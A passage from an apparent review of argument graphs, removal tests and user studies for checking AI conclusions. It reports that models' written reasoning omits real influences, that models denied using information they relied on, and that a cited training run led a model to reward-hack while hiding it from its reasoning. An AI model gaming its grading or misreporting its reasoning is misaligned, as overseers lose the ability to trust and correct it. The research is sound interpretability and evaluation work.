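To find out what such a report depends on, the researchers edited the model's cache, the numerical state it builds up as it processes text. They did this after the model answered but before asking about the source. Removing or replacing the document's part of the cache never changed the report. Swapping in the question-and-answer part from a run with a different kind of document changed it every time. The report therefore depends on a trace left while the model was answering, not on rereading the document afterwards.

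This makes self-reports more interesting than a story invented on request, but it doesn't make them reliable. Afendulev and colleagues say the trace might record that supporting evidence was available, that the model used it, or both. A model that names the document as its source for "Paris" would have answered the same without it. The researchers also kept only runs where the model's original report matched the one they expected, so the experiment cannot show how often such reports are accurate.

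### Written reasoning can omit what mattered

An argument graph built from a model's written reasoning can miss influences on the model's output, because the reasoning can leave them out. Dejl and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025) for the finding that chain-of-thought reasoning fails to mention factors that affect a model's outputs. Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, cite work in which models denied relying on information that they demonstrably used.

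Sarfati and colleagues tested this by giving an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model 354 questions with news articles, then removing the articles one at a time. They ran each version three times and used the variation between runs with all the articles to estimate how much the reasoning changes by chance. In 460 cases, removing an article moved the average forecast by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of these, or 23%, the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance.

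That figure is probably not an exact rate of unfaithful reasoning. An average of three runs is noisy, so some of the 460 shifts may have been unrelated to the missing article. The researchers also measured changes in reasoning by comparing words and characters, which could miss a short but important change. Still, changes in the forecast correlated only weakly with changes in the reasoning (0.215).

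The model's reasoning was much more explicit about articles that the researchers added. When they added a misleading article, the model adopted the false evidence without mentioning it in only 12 of 489 questions. Reasoning that discusses an added article can therefore still be a poor guide to which real articles mattered.

Training can make omissions more common. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google examined a small training run, separate from any production model, that had put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run concerned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the grading to get a high score without doing the task properly. During training, features associated with hacking increased by 26% in the model's solutions, while hacking-related terms in its reasoning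 fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

A graph built from such reasoning would have the same gaps. If the model does not write down an influence, the graph contains no argument for it, so a user cannot test whether removing it would change the claim. Reasoning that is faithful at one stage of training may not be faithful later, so researchers have to repeat these tests when a model changes.

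### Are checkable reasons enough?

In *The Argument is the Explanation*, Cakar and Kristensson (2026) think that users need reasoning they can verify more than an account of the model's internal processing. They observe that we can't see how other people's brains reach conclusions either. We ask people for arguments and evidence, and judge those. They want to treat AI the same way.

Cakar and Kristensson apply this idea to risk assessments written by a team of AI agents. A language model picks out the statements in an assessment, and a classifier decides whether each statement supports another, attacks it or does neither. A program then computes which sets of statements are acceptable together. Users can add a list of facts, and the program flags the statements that these facts contradict. In a demonstration, the program found contradictions that the researchers had planted.

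The measured results concern how well the system analyzes arguments. The language model scored 94.44 out of 100 for finding the boundaries of arguments in student essays, 5.7 points above the best comparable earlier result. The best classifier scored 0.81 out of 1 on a collection of short argumentative texts, and the smaller one that was deployed scored 0.79. The smaller classifier found about 70% of the attacks in one detailed test, so a statement could seem undisputed because the classifier missed an objection.

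These scores compare the graphs with human annotators' readings of texts written by people. Cakar and Kristensson did not test whether a graph matches what the agents relied on, and they don't think it has to match. They also did not test whether the graphs help users verify an assessment, although their view depends on the graphs doing so.

Bowers and Ludäscher take a similar position. They separate how an AI system discovers an answer from how people justify accepting it, and want systems to supply evidence that others can check without trusting the model. In one of their examples, a model outputs the claim that 474,397,531 is prime, then supplies a certificate that anyone can check by arithmetic. The certificate includes the prime factorization of 474,397,530, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³, and another number that passes certain tests. Knowing how the model found the certificate would give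 us no further reason to accept that 474,397,531 is prime.

Their other main example is a legal dispute about whether a woman could sue a hotel over its website when she never intended to stay there. The model turned four legal briefs into a graph with 40 arguments, 52 attacks and 40 supports, then wrote a program to check it. The program confirms that every link joins two arguments that exist. It also prints "Temporal consistency verified", although the published code does not compare any dates. Even a better program of this kind could not detect an important argument that the model had left out of the graph, and the model itself wrote that an expert would need to check the law.

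Omissions matter much more for the legal graph than for the certificate. If a model produced the arson conclusion first and then selected evidence to support it, every item it listed might be accurate even though the list omitted the electrician's report. Checkable reasons are therefore enough for defeasible claims only if someone also looks for the reasons the model left out. In court, the other side's lawyers have an incentive to do this. A user reading an AI system's answer on their own may not have the time or the full file.

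We also don't always judge people by their arguments alone. An employer may have a good reason on paper for rejecting a candidate, but in a discrimination case the court will ask whether it was the real reason. Similarly, sound reasons for a defendant's risk rating would not have excused the bias in the classifier described earlier.

Suppose a laboratory withdraws one of its reports. An investigator on a single case needs to know whether the remaining evidence supports arson, and can find out from a sound and complete graph, whatever the model relied on. A police force that has stored thousands of AI answers needs to know which of them would have been different without the report. It could use the graphs written with those answers to decide where to look first, but it would have to run the model again to find out.

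## How far can the result of a removal test be trusted?

A program can run a removal test correctly and still mislead the user, because the result depends on the formula, the scores and the graph. The user cannot tell from the calculation whether any of these is wrong.

### The same file under other formulas

When we scored the three-item arson file with DF-QuAD, the claim stood as long as the anonymous note scored above 0.077. The note had a score of 0.3, which left plenty of room for doubt. Quadratic energy, the semantics in ArgRAG, removes almost all of that room. With *E* again standing for the strength of an argument's supporters minus that of its attackers, its formula simplifies to

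*σ* = *τ* / (1 + *E*²), if *E* ≤ 0

*σ* = *τ* + (1 − *τ*) × *E*² / (1 + *E*²), if *E* > 0

The note reduces the strength of the electrician's report from 0.65 to 0.65 / 1.09 ≈ 0.596. The laboratory report, at 0.6, is stronger by less than 0.004, so the claim ends at 0.500007. If *n* is the note's score, the two reports tie when 0.65 / (1 + *n*²) = 0.6, which gives *n* ≈ 0.289. A user who gave the note 0.28 instead of 0.30 would get the opposite verdict.

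Two more examples show how much the choice of formula matters. *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems* (2018) suggests a version of DF-QuAD that squares the strengths of attackers and supporters for mathematical convenience, since squaring removes a sudden change of slope. Kampik and colleagues list the Euler-based semantics, in which *σ* = 1 − (1 − *τ*²) / (1 + *τ*e^*E*).

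| Semantics | Electrician's report | Claim of arson | Score the note needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.455 | 0.5725 | 0.077 |
| DF-QuAD with squared strengths | 0.592 | 0.505 | 0.277 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.596 | 0.500007 | 0.289 |
| Euler-based | 0.610 | 0.498 | 0.382 |

The claim starts at the threshold of 0.5, so under all four formulas it stands exactly when the laboratory report ends up stronger than the electrician's. The formulas differ only in how much a note with a score of 0.3 weakens the electrician's report. DF-QuAD reduces its strength by 30%, and the others reduce it by between 6% and 9%.

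Kampik and colleagues compare semantics by general principles, such as balance, which requires an argument to keep its base score if its attackers and supporters are equally strong. DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and the Euler-based semantics all satisfy balance, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

Suppose we knew for certain that the electrician never entered the room, so the note's score is 1. DF-QuAD then reduces the score of the electrician's report to 0, which seems right. Quadratic energy leaves it at 0.325, and the Euler-based semantics at 0.534. Under the Euler-based formula, no number of attackers can push an argument's score below the square of its base score, so this report could never fall below 0.42.

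*Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) points out that DF-QuAD's combined scores saturate. This makes DF-QuAD do worse when attackers accumulate. Under quadratic energy, one attacker with a strength of 1 lowers a claim from 0.5 to 0.25 and a second lowers it to 0.1, so a removal test would show that each matters. DF-QuAD therefore seems better suited to an undercutting attack like the note's, and quadratic energy to several separate objections, but a graph normally applies one formula throughout.

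These scores have no defined meaning as probabilities, so no measurement can show whether a note scored 0.3 should take off 30% or 8%. A user can at least repeat the test under several formulas. In the arson file, deleting either the note or the laboratory report overturns the claim under the first three formulas. That result is safer to rely on than any of the tipping points.

### The threshold and the starting score

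A threshold that suits one formula may not suit another. Under quadratic energy, deleting the note lowers the claim's strength from 0.500007 to 0.4988. This reverses the verdict, but a program that rounds to two decimal places would display 0.50 both times. If the threshold were 0.49, deleting the note would reverse the verdict under DF-QuAD, where the strength falls to 0.475, but not under quadratic energy. If the threshold were 0.55, then with all the evidence in place the claim would stand under DF-QuAD but fail under quadratic energy.

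The claim's base score matters just as much. In the debate about performance-enhancing drugs from *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, removing two links reversed the verdict. A second model had estimated the claim's base score at 0.385. Working back from the final scores with the DF-QuAD formula, we find that the supporters outweighed the attackers by 0.229 with the two links and by 0.174 without them. With these margins, we can recompute the verdict for other base scores.

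| Starting score | With the two links | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.491, false | 0.455, false |
| 0.385 | 0.526, true | 0.492, false |
| 0.42 | 0.553, true | 0.521, true |
| 0.5 | 0.615, true | 0.587, true |

The links are jointly decisive only if the starting score is between about 0.351 and 0.395. If the second model had been slightly more or less confident, the same removal would not have changed the claim.

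Starting every claim at 0.5 would avoid relying on this estimate, but it reduced accuracy from 78.4% to 74.8% across that paper's whole test. Taking the starting score from the model that wrote the arguments gave 75.3%. A user should therefore see the starting score alongside the evidence and find out whether a modest change to that score would alter the list of decisive items.

### How accurate are the reliability scores?

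Language models often supply the scores, and they are better at recognizing very good or very bad sources than at judging those in between. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the homepage text of 2,302 news outlets and compared their ratings with those of two professional rating services, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. The models identified 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but GPT-4o mini also rated 33% of the reliable ones as unreliable.

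Media Bias/Fact Check grades the credibility of news outlets as high, medium or low. The models agreed with it on more than 90% of the outlets graded high or low. Of the medium-credibility outlets, GPT-4o mini rated 75% unreliable, Llama 3.1 rated 66% unreliable, and Gemini 1.5 Flash rated about half unreliable. Removing an article from one of these outlets could therefore change the conclusion under one model's scores but not under another's.

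All three models were also more likely to call a reliable outlet unreliable if it leaned right. If two equally reliable outlets disagreed, scores like these would favour the one on the left, and a removal test would count the difference in scores as a difference in the evidence.

The scoring method can matter as much as the model. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods in the system of Freedman and colleagues. One asks the model how confident it is in an argument. The other three generate ten versions of the text and measure their consistency in different ways.

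Simply asking had the best or tied-best accuracy in 25 of 36 set-ups and was never significantly worse than the best method. In one set-up with the model Gemma 2, its accuracy on claims that need several steps of reasoning was 65.6%, compared with 46.4% to 52.6% for the other methods. Zhou and colleagues used small models and ran each test only once, but a gap this large shows that a poor scoring method can make the verdicts little better than guesses.

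Zhou and colleagues put the other three methods' results on a scale from 0 to 1 by sorting them into 20 groups. A score of 0.3 therefore gives an argument's rank among the others, not its reliability, and whether an argument "deserves" more than 0.289 is the wrong question. The accuracy figures also cover only the final verdicts. Two bad scores can cancel out in the verdict, but a removal test that deletes one of the two arguments would expose the other's bad score.

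Model scores are still better than none in some settings. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, replacing ArgRAG's uniform score of 0.5 with a model's estimates improved accuracy in all six tests, by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points.

### Do models act on their own ratings?

A model may rate one source as more credible but give the answer supported by another. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organizations, and attributed each version to a different invented source. They measured how far the sources shifted each model's answer, then asked the models which kind of source was more credible.

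In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference pointed the same way as the preference in its answers but was significantly stronger. In another 38, the model significantly preferred one source in its answers and the other when asked. For instance, two models favoured younger people's information over older people's, but rated older people as more credible. An argument graph that used these ratings could describe the evidence sensibly but poorly predict what the model would do without one of the documents.

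Models may also overlook explicit warnings. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters could predict if a risk would be high or low from two conflicting sources. In some tests one source was more recent, and in others one had an obvious defect, such as half its numbers missing or a note that the underlying observations were corrupted. The models favoured the recent source more consistently than the sound one. They also tended to do better when the correct source came last, so deleting a document and rerunning a model can affect the answer partly by changing which document comes last.

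### Do people grade sources any better?

Since the Second World War, intelligence services have used a grading scale called the Admiralty Code, which NATO also uses. Raters give the source a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) and the information a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the rater cannot judge.

The two grades should be independent, since a good source can pass on a false rumour. But Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that raters mostly gave matching grades, such as A1, B2 or C3. In a 1975 experiment by Samet, US army captains used reports with different grades to choose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. They also gave a probability for each grade. In a third of cases, these probabilities contradicted their choices or did not distinguish between the two camps.

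Turning these grades into base scores creates other problems. The colleague's note in the arson file is anonymous, so an analyst who had never dealt with its writer would probably give the source an F. An F means the source's reliability is unknown, not low, so it doesn't correspond to any particular score. Whether the claim stands may then depend on which score the program assigns to an F.

A grade of 1 already counts confirmation from other sources, so a graph that also includes those sources as supporters counts them twice. If a user deletes the confirming report, the grade of the report it confirmed should fall too, but an ordinary removal test leaves that report's base score unchanged, so the claim looks more robust than it is.

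### When the graph itself is wrong

Errors in the graph can distort the result of a removal test more than errors in the scores. Suppose a door log shows the electrician entering the room, but a language model omits the log from the graph. A different error would be to record the note as direct support for arson, when it helps that case only by attacking the electrician's report. The table uses DF-QuAD and gives the log a base score of 0.9.

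| Graph | Claim of arson | Single items whose removal changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Door log missing | 0.5725, stands | Note; laboratory report |
| Door log included, attacking the note | 0.485, fails | Electrician's report; door log |
| Door log missing, note recorded as support for arson | 0.535, stands | Note; laboratory report |

Adding one missing counterargument changes the verdict and replaces the entire list of decisive items. A user who saw only the first graph would check the note and the laboratory report, but would have no reason from the test to look for a door log.

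Testing one item at a time would not reveal the misread link, because the first and third graphs give the same verdicts. They differ only after someone removes both the laboratory report and the electrician's. The claim then returns to 0.5 in the first graph and does not stand, but it rises to 0.65 in the third, where the program concludes that the fire was arson from a note that contains nothing about arson. Removing nearly all the evidence can therefore be a good way to check a graph, because it is easy to see what the last item should establish.

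*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* gives some idea of how much the choice of arguments matters. Its debate method reached 72.4% accuracy when the claim started at 0.5 and each argument had a single score. Freedman and colleagues' method reached 64.6% with the same language model, formula and starting score. The main remaining difference is that the debate method generates arguments from each speaker's viewpoint.

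### ArgGYM: can language models work out what stands?

Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, test whether language models can reason correctly about such structures. Their benchmark, from September 2026, uses ASPIC+, the framework with undermining, undercutting and rebutting attacks, and a program creates the problems:

1. It picks one of twelve tasks, one of fifteen levels of complexity and a way of ranking arguments.
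2. It builds a set of premises, rules, conflicts and preferences, and checks that the problem contains the kind of reasoning the task requires.
3. An argumentation engine computes which claims stand. The program discards any problem that fails a check.

The fixed test has 1,440 problems. Deveci and colleagues recomputed the claims' statuses with a second, independently written engine, and the two engines agreed on every problem. When a task asks a model to change the premises or rules, the first engine applies the change and checks whether it has the required effect, so any change that works counts as correct.

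One task is close to a removal test. The model reads about an update and must say which claims change status and what their new status is. In another, the model must say why a claim fails and which arguments defeat it. In a third, the model turns a description in simplified English into premises and rules. The table shows how often some of the 18 models got a whole answer right, using each model's best setting.

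| Model | All problems | Levels 1–5 | Levels 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 88.1% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 76.7% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 39.3% | 58.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0% | 45.2% | 16.0% |

Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's proprietary models were not in the test, so the best current score may be higher.

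On explaining why a claim fails, Gemini 3.8 Flash earned 93.6% of the available partial credit but gave a completely correct answer only 57.5% of the time, so many of its wrong answers were nearly right. A nearly right answer can still give the wrong result in a removal test, because the one defeater the model gets wrong may be the decisive item.

Accuracy also varied with how arguments were ranked. ASPIC+ can compare two arguments by the last defeasible rules they use or by their weakest parts. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9% of problems under the first method and 71.8% under the second, though the comparison is not exact because the two groups contained different problems. The gap is still worrying for anyone who doubts a piece of evidence, because an unreliable premise at the start of a long argument counts under the second method but usually doesn't under the first.

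Training can help, though unevenly. Practice on newly generated problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on unseen problems from 20.4% to 53.3%. The rate rose from 24.4% to 80.0% for changing a set of premises and rules to get a requested result, but only from 16.4% to 26.6% for analysing or formalizing such a set.

These results suggest leaving the calculation to a program. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, a language model that read the finished graph and all its scores was right 75.1% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the formula. A language model would still have to build the graph. We learn less from ArgGYM about how well it would do this, because almost all the problems are in symbols and the exception uses simplified English. A model that does well on ArgGYM could still misread the anonymous note.

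### Copies and other dependent items

Even with accurate scores and links, a removal test can give the wrong result if the items of evidence depend on one another. DF-QuAD and quadratic energy both count two reports with a shared origin as separate evidence, but the error grows at different rates. Suppose that a report with a score of 0.9 contradicts a rumour, and each copy of the rumour scores 0.2. Eleven copies outweigh the report under DF-QuAD, but five are enough under quadratic energy, because it adds the strengths without limit. This allows every separate objection to affect the result, but it also means that fewer copies are needed to distort it.

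Asking a language model to weigh the sources does not solve the problem. In a study by Schuster and colleagues, models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's information could reverse that preference. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%.

Carletti and colleagues tested a less obvious kind of dependence by telling models that a forecasting tool had analysed the same observations they could see, then giving them a forecast that contradicted those observations. The models could rely too heavily on the forecast, although it contained no new observations. In an argument graph, the forecast and the observations would look like two independent items.

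### Removing an observation from a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network can represent these dependencies directly. It links variables with arrows and gives each variable a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. Removing an observation means recomputing the probability of the claim as if nobody had learned that variable's value. For the arson file, we would need numbers like these:

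- The fire is equally likely to be arson or an accident before we see any evidence.
- The laboratory reports accelerant with probability 0.9 after arson and 0.3 after an accident.
- The electrician inspects the room with probability 0.9.
- After an inspection, the electrician reports a fault with probability 0.8 if the fire was an accident and 0.2 if it was arson. Without an inspection, the probability is 0.3 either way.
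- The colleague writes the note with probability 0.2 if there was no inspection and 0.02 if there was one.

To find out what the electrician's report and the note show together, we add up the cases with and without an inspection:

Accident: 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0204

Arson: 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0096

The odds of arson are then (0.9 / 0.3) × (0.0096 / 0.0204) ≈ 1.41, which is a probability of 0.585.

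| Item removed | Probability of arson | DF-QuAD strength |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.5725 |
| Anonymous note | 0.457 | 0.475 |
| Laboratory report | 0.320 | 0.2725 |
| Electrician's report | 0.750 | 0.8 |

The table shows that a Bayesian network can reproduce the note's indirect effect without any links marked as attacks. The note matters because it makes an inspection less likely, and the electrician's report is uninformative without an inspection. We chose probabilities that would give similar results, so the table doesn't show that the two methods usually agree.

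The network also distinguishes between not knowing whether a note exists and knowing that the colleague wrote none. The first case gives the 0.457 in the table, and the second gives 0.452 because the lack of a note is slight evidence that the inspection took place. An argument graph without the note is the same in both cases.

The Bayesian network needs ten numbers, whereas DF-QuAD needed four. A variable with *k* yes-or-no variables pointing to it needs 2^*k* probabilities, and investigators rarely have records from which to estimate them. But they can check the network's probabilities against actual outcomes. If the network is well calibrated, about 58% of the fires to which it gives a 0.58 probability of arson should turn out to be arson. No such check exists for a DF-QuAD strength of 0.5725. A Bayesian network with a missing variable or a misplaced arrow will still give precise probabilities,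 but for a situation that differs from the real one.

### Extracting arguments from a Bayesian network

A probability alone doesn't explain much, so some researchers try to combine probability with argumentation. *Supporting Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Argumentation* (Cerutti, 2021) explores a way to represent reasons, uncertainty and dependencies between evidence together. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (Sevilla, 2021) extracts arguments from a finished network.

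In ASIA, a small network about lung disease, an abnormal X-ray suggests tuberculosis or lung cancer. Ruling out tuberculosis makes cancer more likely, mainly because it removes another explanation of the X-ray. The note supported arson in much the same way, by weakening the electrician's report.

Sevilla's method follows each path from an observation to the claim and computes the factor by which the evidence on that path changes the odds. The strength of an argument is the logarithm of this factor. Together, the X-ray and the absence of tuberculosis have a strength of 2.98, so they multiply the odds of lung cancer by about 20.

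The method then checks whether it can present two arguments separately. They are independent if the product of their separate effects equals their combined effect. If the difference exceeds a chosen limit, the method merges them into one argument. DF-QuAD does not include this check.

Sevilla tested whether the extracted arguments combine to give the network's own answer, using 200 random questions from ASIA and 200 from ALARM, a medical monitoring network with 37 variables and 509 parameters. The benchmark was message passing, a standard method that is approximate in networks with loops. The table compares the arguments' errors with those from ignoring the evidence.

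| Error | ASIA, arguments | ASIA, evidence ignored | ALARM, arguments | ALARM, evidence ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, in percentage points | 7.8 | 17.2 | 8.6 | 22.4 |
| 95% of errors were below | 27.8 | 87.0 | 37.3 | 81.8 |
| Average, in log odds | 1.28 | 1.49 | 2.01 | 2.06 |

The arguments usually gave a roughly correct probability, but in the ALARM network they were hardly better than ignoring the evidence when measured in log odds. Sevilla suggests that the shortcuts needed for a network of that size may be the cause. The number of possible paths grows so fast with network size that the program had to ignore long ones and limit how many it combined.

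An average error of eight percentage points is too large for a removal test on a close case. In the arson example, removing the note moves the probability by only 13 points, from 0.585 to 0.457. It is safer to remove the observation from the network itself, recompute the probability, and use the extracted arguments only to explain why it changed.

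## Do such explanations help people judge AI conclusions?

An explanation helps people judge AI conclusions if they then accept more sound ones, reject more unsound ones, or get better at finding the weak piece of evidence behind a doubtful one. People may also like the tool, feel that they understand the case, or trust the system more, but this can happen even while their judgement gets worse.

Researchers call it over-reliance when people follow an AI system that is wrong, and under-reliance when they reject one that is right. A user's overall accuracy can hide both. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions, and a user follows it 70% of the time when it is right and 50% when it is wrong. An explanation then raises both rates by 10 percentage points.

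| The system is right on | User's accuracy before | User's accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of questions | 66% | 72% |
| 40% of questions | 58% | 56% |

In both rows, the explanation makes the user defer more. With a good system, this deference looks like better judgement. A useful study therefore has to report how often people followed right advice separately from how often they followed wrong advice. The expert evaluations of argumentation tools did not do this.

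### What intelligence analysts thought of CISpaces

*Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2022) evaluated CISpaces, the argument-mapping tool for analysts, with six experts from the UK and the US. The analysts watched a ten-minute video showing how to build an analysis, check its provenance and compute the hypotheses. They then answered 35 multiple-choice questions on a five-point scale and 17 open questions. The analysts did not use the tool on a case, so the study measured how useful they expected it to be.

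The six analysts' median answer was above neutral on most questions, and they agreed that the tool could make analysis more robust and help analysts choose between hypotheses. They liked being able to see where each hypothesis had support and to follow a colleague's reasoning. One analyst pointed out that a single piece of information often appears in several reports and looks like several pieces, and all six thought tracking provenance was very important.

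The main barrier was time. One analyst expected that writing out the nodes and building the diagrams would take ten times as long, and added that "time is the one thing that analysts don't have". All six wanted a training module and a manual. They also raised concerns about compatibility with existing systems, limited bandwidth and security restrictions on sharing information. They thought the tool would suit longer projects, complex problems with many analysts, and the training of new analysts.

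Toniolo and colleagues conclude that their methods may improve performance in intelligence analysis, and six experts agreed in a questionnaire. The team also tried to model what drives people's intention to use the tool, but got some odd results, such as a negative link between ease of use and usefulness, which they attribute to the small sample.

### Did ArgTrust improve decisions?

Salvit and colleagues had 22 people use their tool, ArgTrust, which recomputes conclusions when users change how much they trust a source. The participants were psychology students, computer science students and technical employees of an engineering company, and none had used decision-making software before. They practised on a short problem about whether to take a train or a taxi to the airport.

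In the main task, participants played an intelligence analyst after an earthquake in a fictional country. They had to decide which of two rebel militias, the Reds or the Lions, was encouraging more violence. The army had faced many attacks by the Reds and only some by the Lions. But reconnaissance had found many vehicles outside the Lions' headquarters, and paid informants in the Lions reported orders to increase the violence. Participants first decided from the text alone and explained their decision, then reconsidered it using ArgTrust. The whole session took about an hour.

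Five of the 22 changed their decision. Participants also rated, on a ten-point scale, how well they understood the scenario and how hard it was to analyse.

| Group | Understanding, before and after | Difficulty, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology students (6) | 7.8, 7.0 | 5.1, 7.0 |
| Computer science students (7) | 7.9, 8.6 | 4.7, 4.6 |
| Technical employees (9) | 6.9, 7.2 | 5.4, 5.0 |

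Salvit and colleagues take the five changed decisions as a sign that the argument graphs showed people things they had missed. But no comparison group reconsidered the scenario without the tool, so some of the five might have changed their minds just from reading it a second time. The researchers wanted to know whether people found the information useful and whether it changed their opinions. They did not score either answer as correct, so we can't tell whether the new decisions were better.

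The differences between the groups are suggestive, but the study included only six psychology students. Salvit and colleagues suspect that these students were less used to symbols and graphs, and recommend more training for non-technical users. An explanation that only technical users can follow would poorly suit the loan applicants and complainants whom contestable AI is supposed to serve.

### The premises people leave out

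An argument graph shows steps that people usually skip. *What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Gothenburg, examined medical conversations without AI and an experiment in which lay people discussed AI-assisted personality assessments. In both settings, people often explained a judgement with an enthymeme, an argument that leaves out one or more premises. For example, a doctor might say that a patient will probably be satisfied with back surgery because their back pain is relatively mild. The listener fills in the warrant, the unstated premise that patients with milder pain tend to be more satisfied.

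A short explanation that leaves out the warrant works only if the listener fills in the right one. Berman shows that for generalised linear models, a simple kind of statistical model, a listener would naturally supply the warrant that the model uses. More complex models have no obvious warrants, so the same short explanation could mislead.

Berman tried explanations of this kind in a design workshop on software that predicts the outcome of spinal surgery. Four orthopaedic surgeons took part, one by email, and one was also a collaborator on the research. The software showed each surgeon a randomly generated patient and the estimated probability of a good outcome. It also listed up to three factors that raised the probability compared with an average patient, and up to three that lowered it. The surgeons had to imagine that the patient wanted to know why the computer had given that figure.

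One surgeon read out an answer that gave a 76% chance of being satisfied, 10% worse than average, because of long-lasting back pain, other illnesses and age. This matched what the software displayed. Two participants were unsure how to explain that the prediction came from historical data. One asked whether they could say it was based on patients who had given similar answers to the questionnaire, but the models use all patients with the same diagnosis.

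An expert also asked whether satisfaction changes with age in a straight line, as the model assumed. Berman checked and found a slight curve in the data, with a peak at around 35. The explanation had exposed a warrant and the expert found something wrong with it, which is the kind of help we are looking for. But this was a single remark, and the workshop did not test whether surgeons could spot bad predictions. The models for satisfaction would rank a satisfied patient above one who wasn't only 65% to 69% of the time, so a surgeon could repeat the explanation perfectly and still pass on a poor prediction.

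### Doctors rate three kinds of explanation

Physicians in another study asked for information about reliability. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, showed eight of them ten real cases of patients who had briefly lost consciousness. Each case came with three explanations of the diagnosis:

- two features of the case that supported it
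- what would have had to be different for each of the other two diagnoses to be more likely
- why the other two diagnoses could be ruled out

The second kind is closest to a removal test. The physicians found the first kind the easiest to understand and the most plausible. Most of them would not have used any of the three kinds to explain a case to a colleague, although they often ruled out other diagnoses in their own explanations. In interviews, they said nobody had told them how reliable the explanations were or how certain the predictions were.

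These ratings don't show which explanation would lead to better diagnoses. In eight of the ten cases, every physician had already given the correct diagnosis before seeing an explanation, which left little to improve. Liedeker and colleagues also adjusted the first kind of explanation. If medical experts did not consider the model's most important features relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced them with less important features that the experts did consider relevant. This makes an explanation more plausible but less faithful to the model, and it would hide the cases in which the model had relied on something it shouldn't have.

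### Experiments with right and wrong answers

Controlled experiments from 2025 and 2026 come closer to measuring whether explanations help. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants checked a language model's reasoning in several formats. They were most accurate with an interactive graph of the steps, and were also better at finding the exact step that was wrong. This is good evidence that graphs help people find logical faults. But someone reading the arson file has to decide which documents to believe, and the reasoning from those documents might have no logical faults.

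Links to provenance also look promising. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot that cites the analytic steps behind its claims about data. In one experiment, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another, they rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the citations than with either computer code or no explanation. Explanations ought to raise ratings of correct claims and lower ratings of incorrect ones, but these experiments measured only ratings of accuracy, not decisions.

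Explanations in prose have done less well. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers, some of which the researchers knew to be wrong. They could consult the full source document, passages a search program picked from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People worked faster with the passages than with the full document, with comparable quality. The explanations were also quick to use, but people using them relied too much on the AI and were less accurate. Long answers could make the problem worse.

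Two other experiments found little benefit from written explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations had no significant effect on accuracy, but people followed the AI's prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), all three groups saw the system's uncertainty as a number, and two also got an explanation of either the verdict or the uncertainty. Over-reliance did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants could identify errors by comparing an explanation with the underlying evidence, which suggests that explanations are safer when shown alongside that evidence.

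None of these experiments isolates the effect of showing people the decisive evidence. Nowak and colleagues plan to study whether their argument maps help people detect planted errors. Research on counterfactual explanations has a similar gap. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed many ways to generate them, but only a few papers test them on users.

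A suitable experiment would give everyone the same AI answers and documents. One group would also see the decisive sets, another the full argument graph, and a third a list as short as the decisive sets but made up of documents chosen for their relevance to the question. The third group is needed because any short list might help by giving people less to read. Some answers would depend on a planted unreliable document. The researchers would record how often people rejected those answers, how often they rejected sound ones, and whether they could identify the unreliable document.

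### What senior officials want to know

Without such an experiment, we can still ask people who act on AI conclusions what they need. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) did this in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*. They worked for CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, on behalf of the UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. They held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to an election security scenario using outputs from an imaginary but technically plausible AI system.

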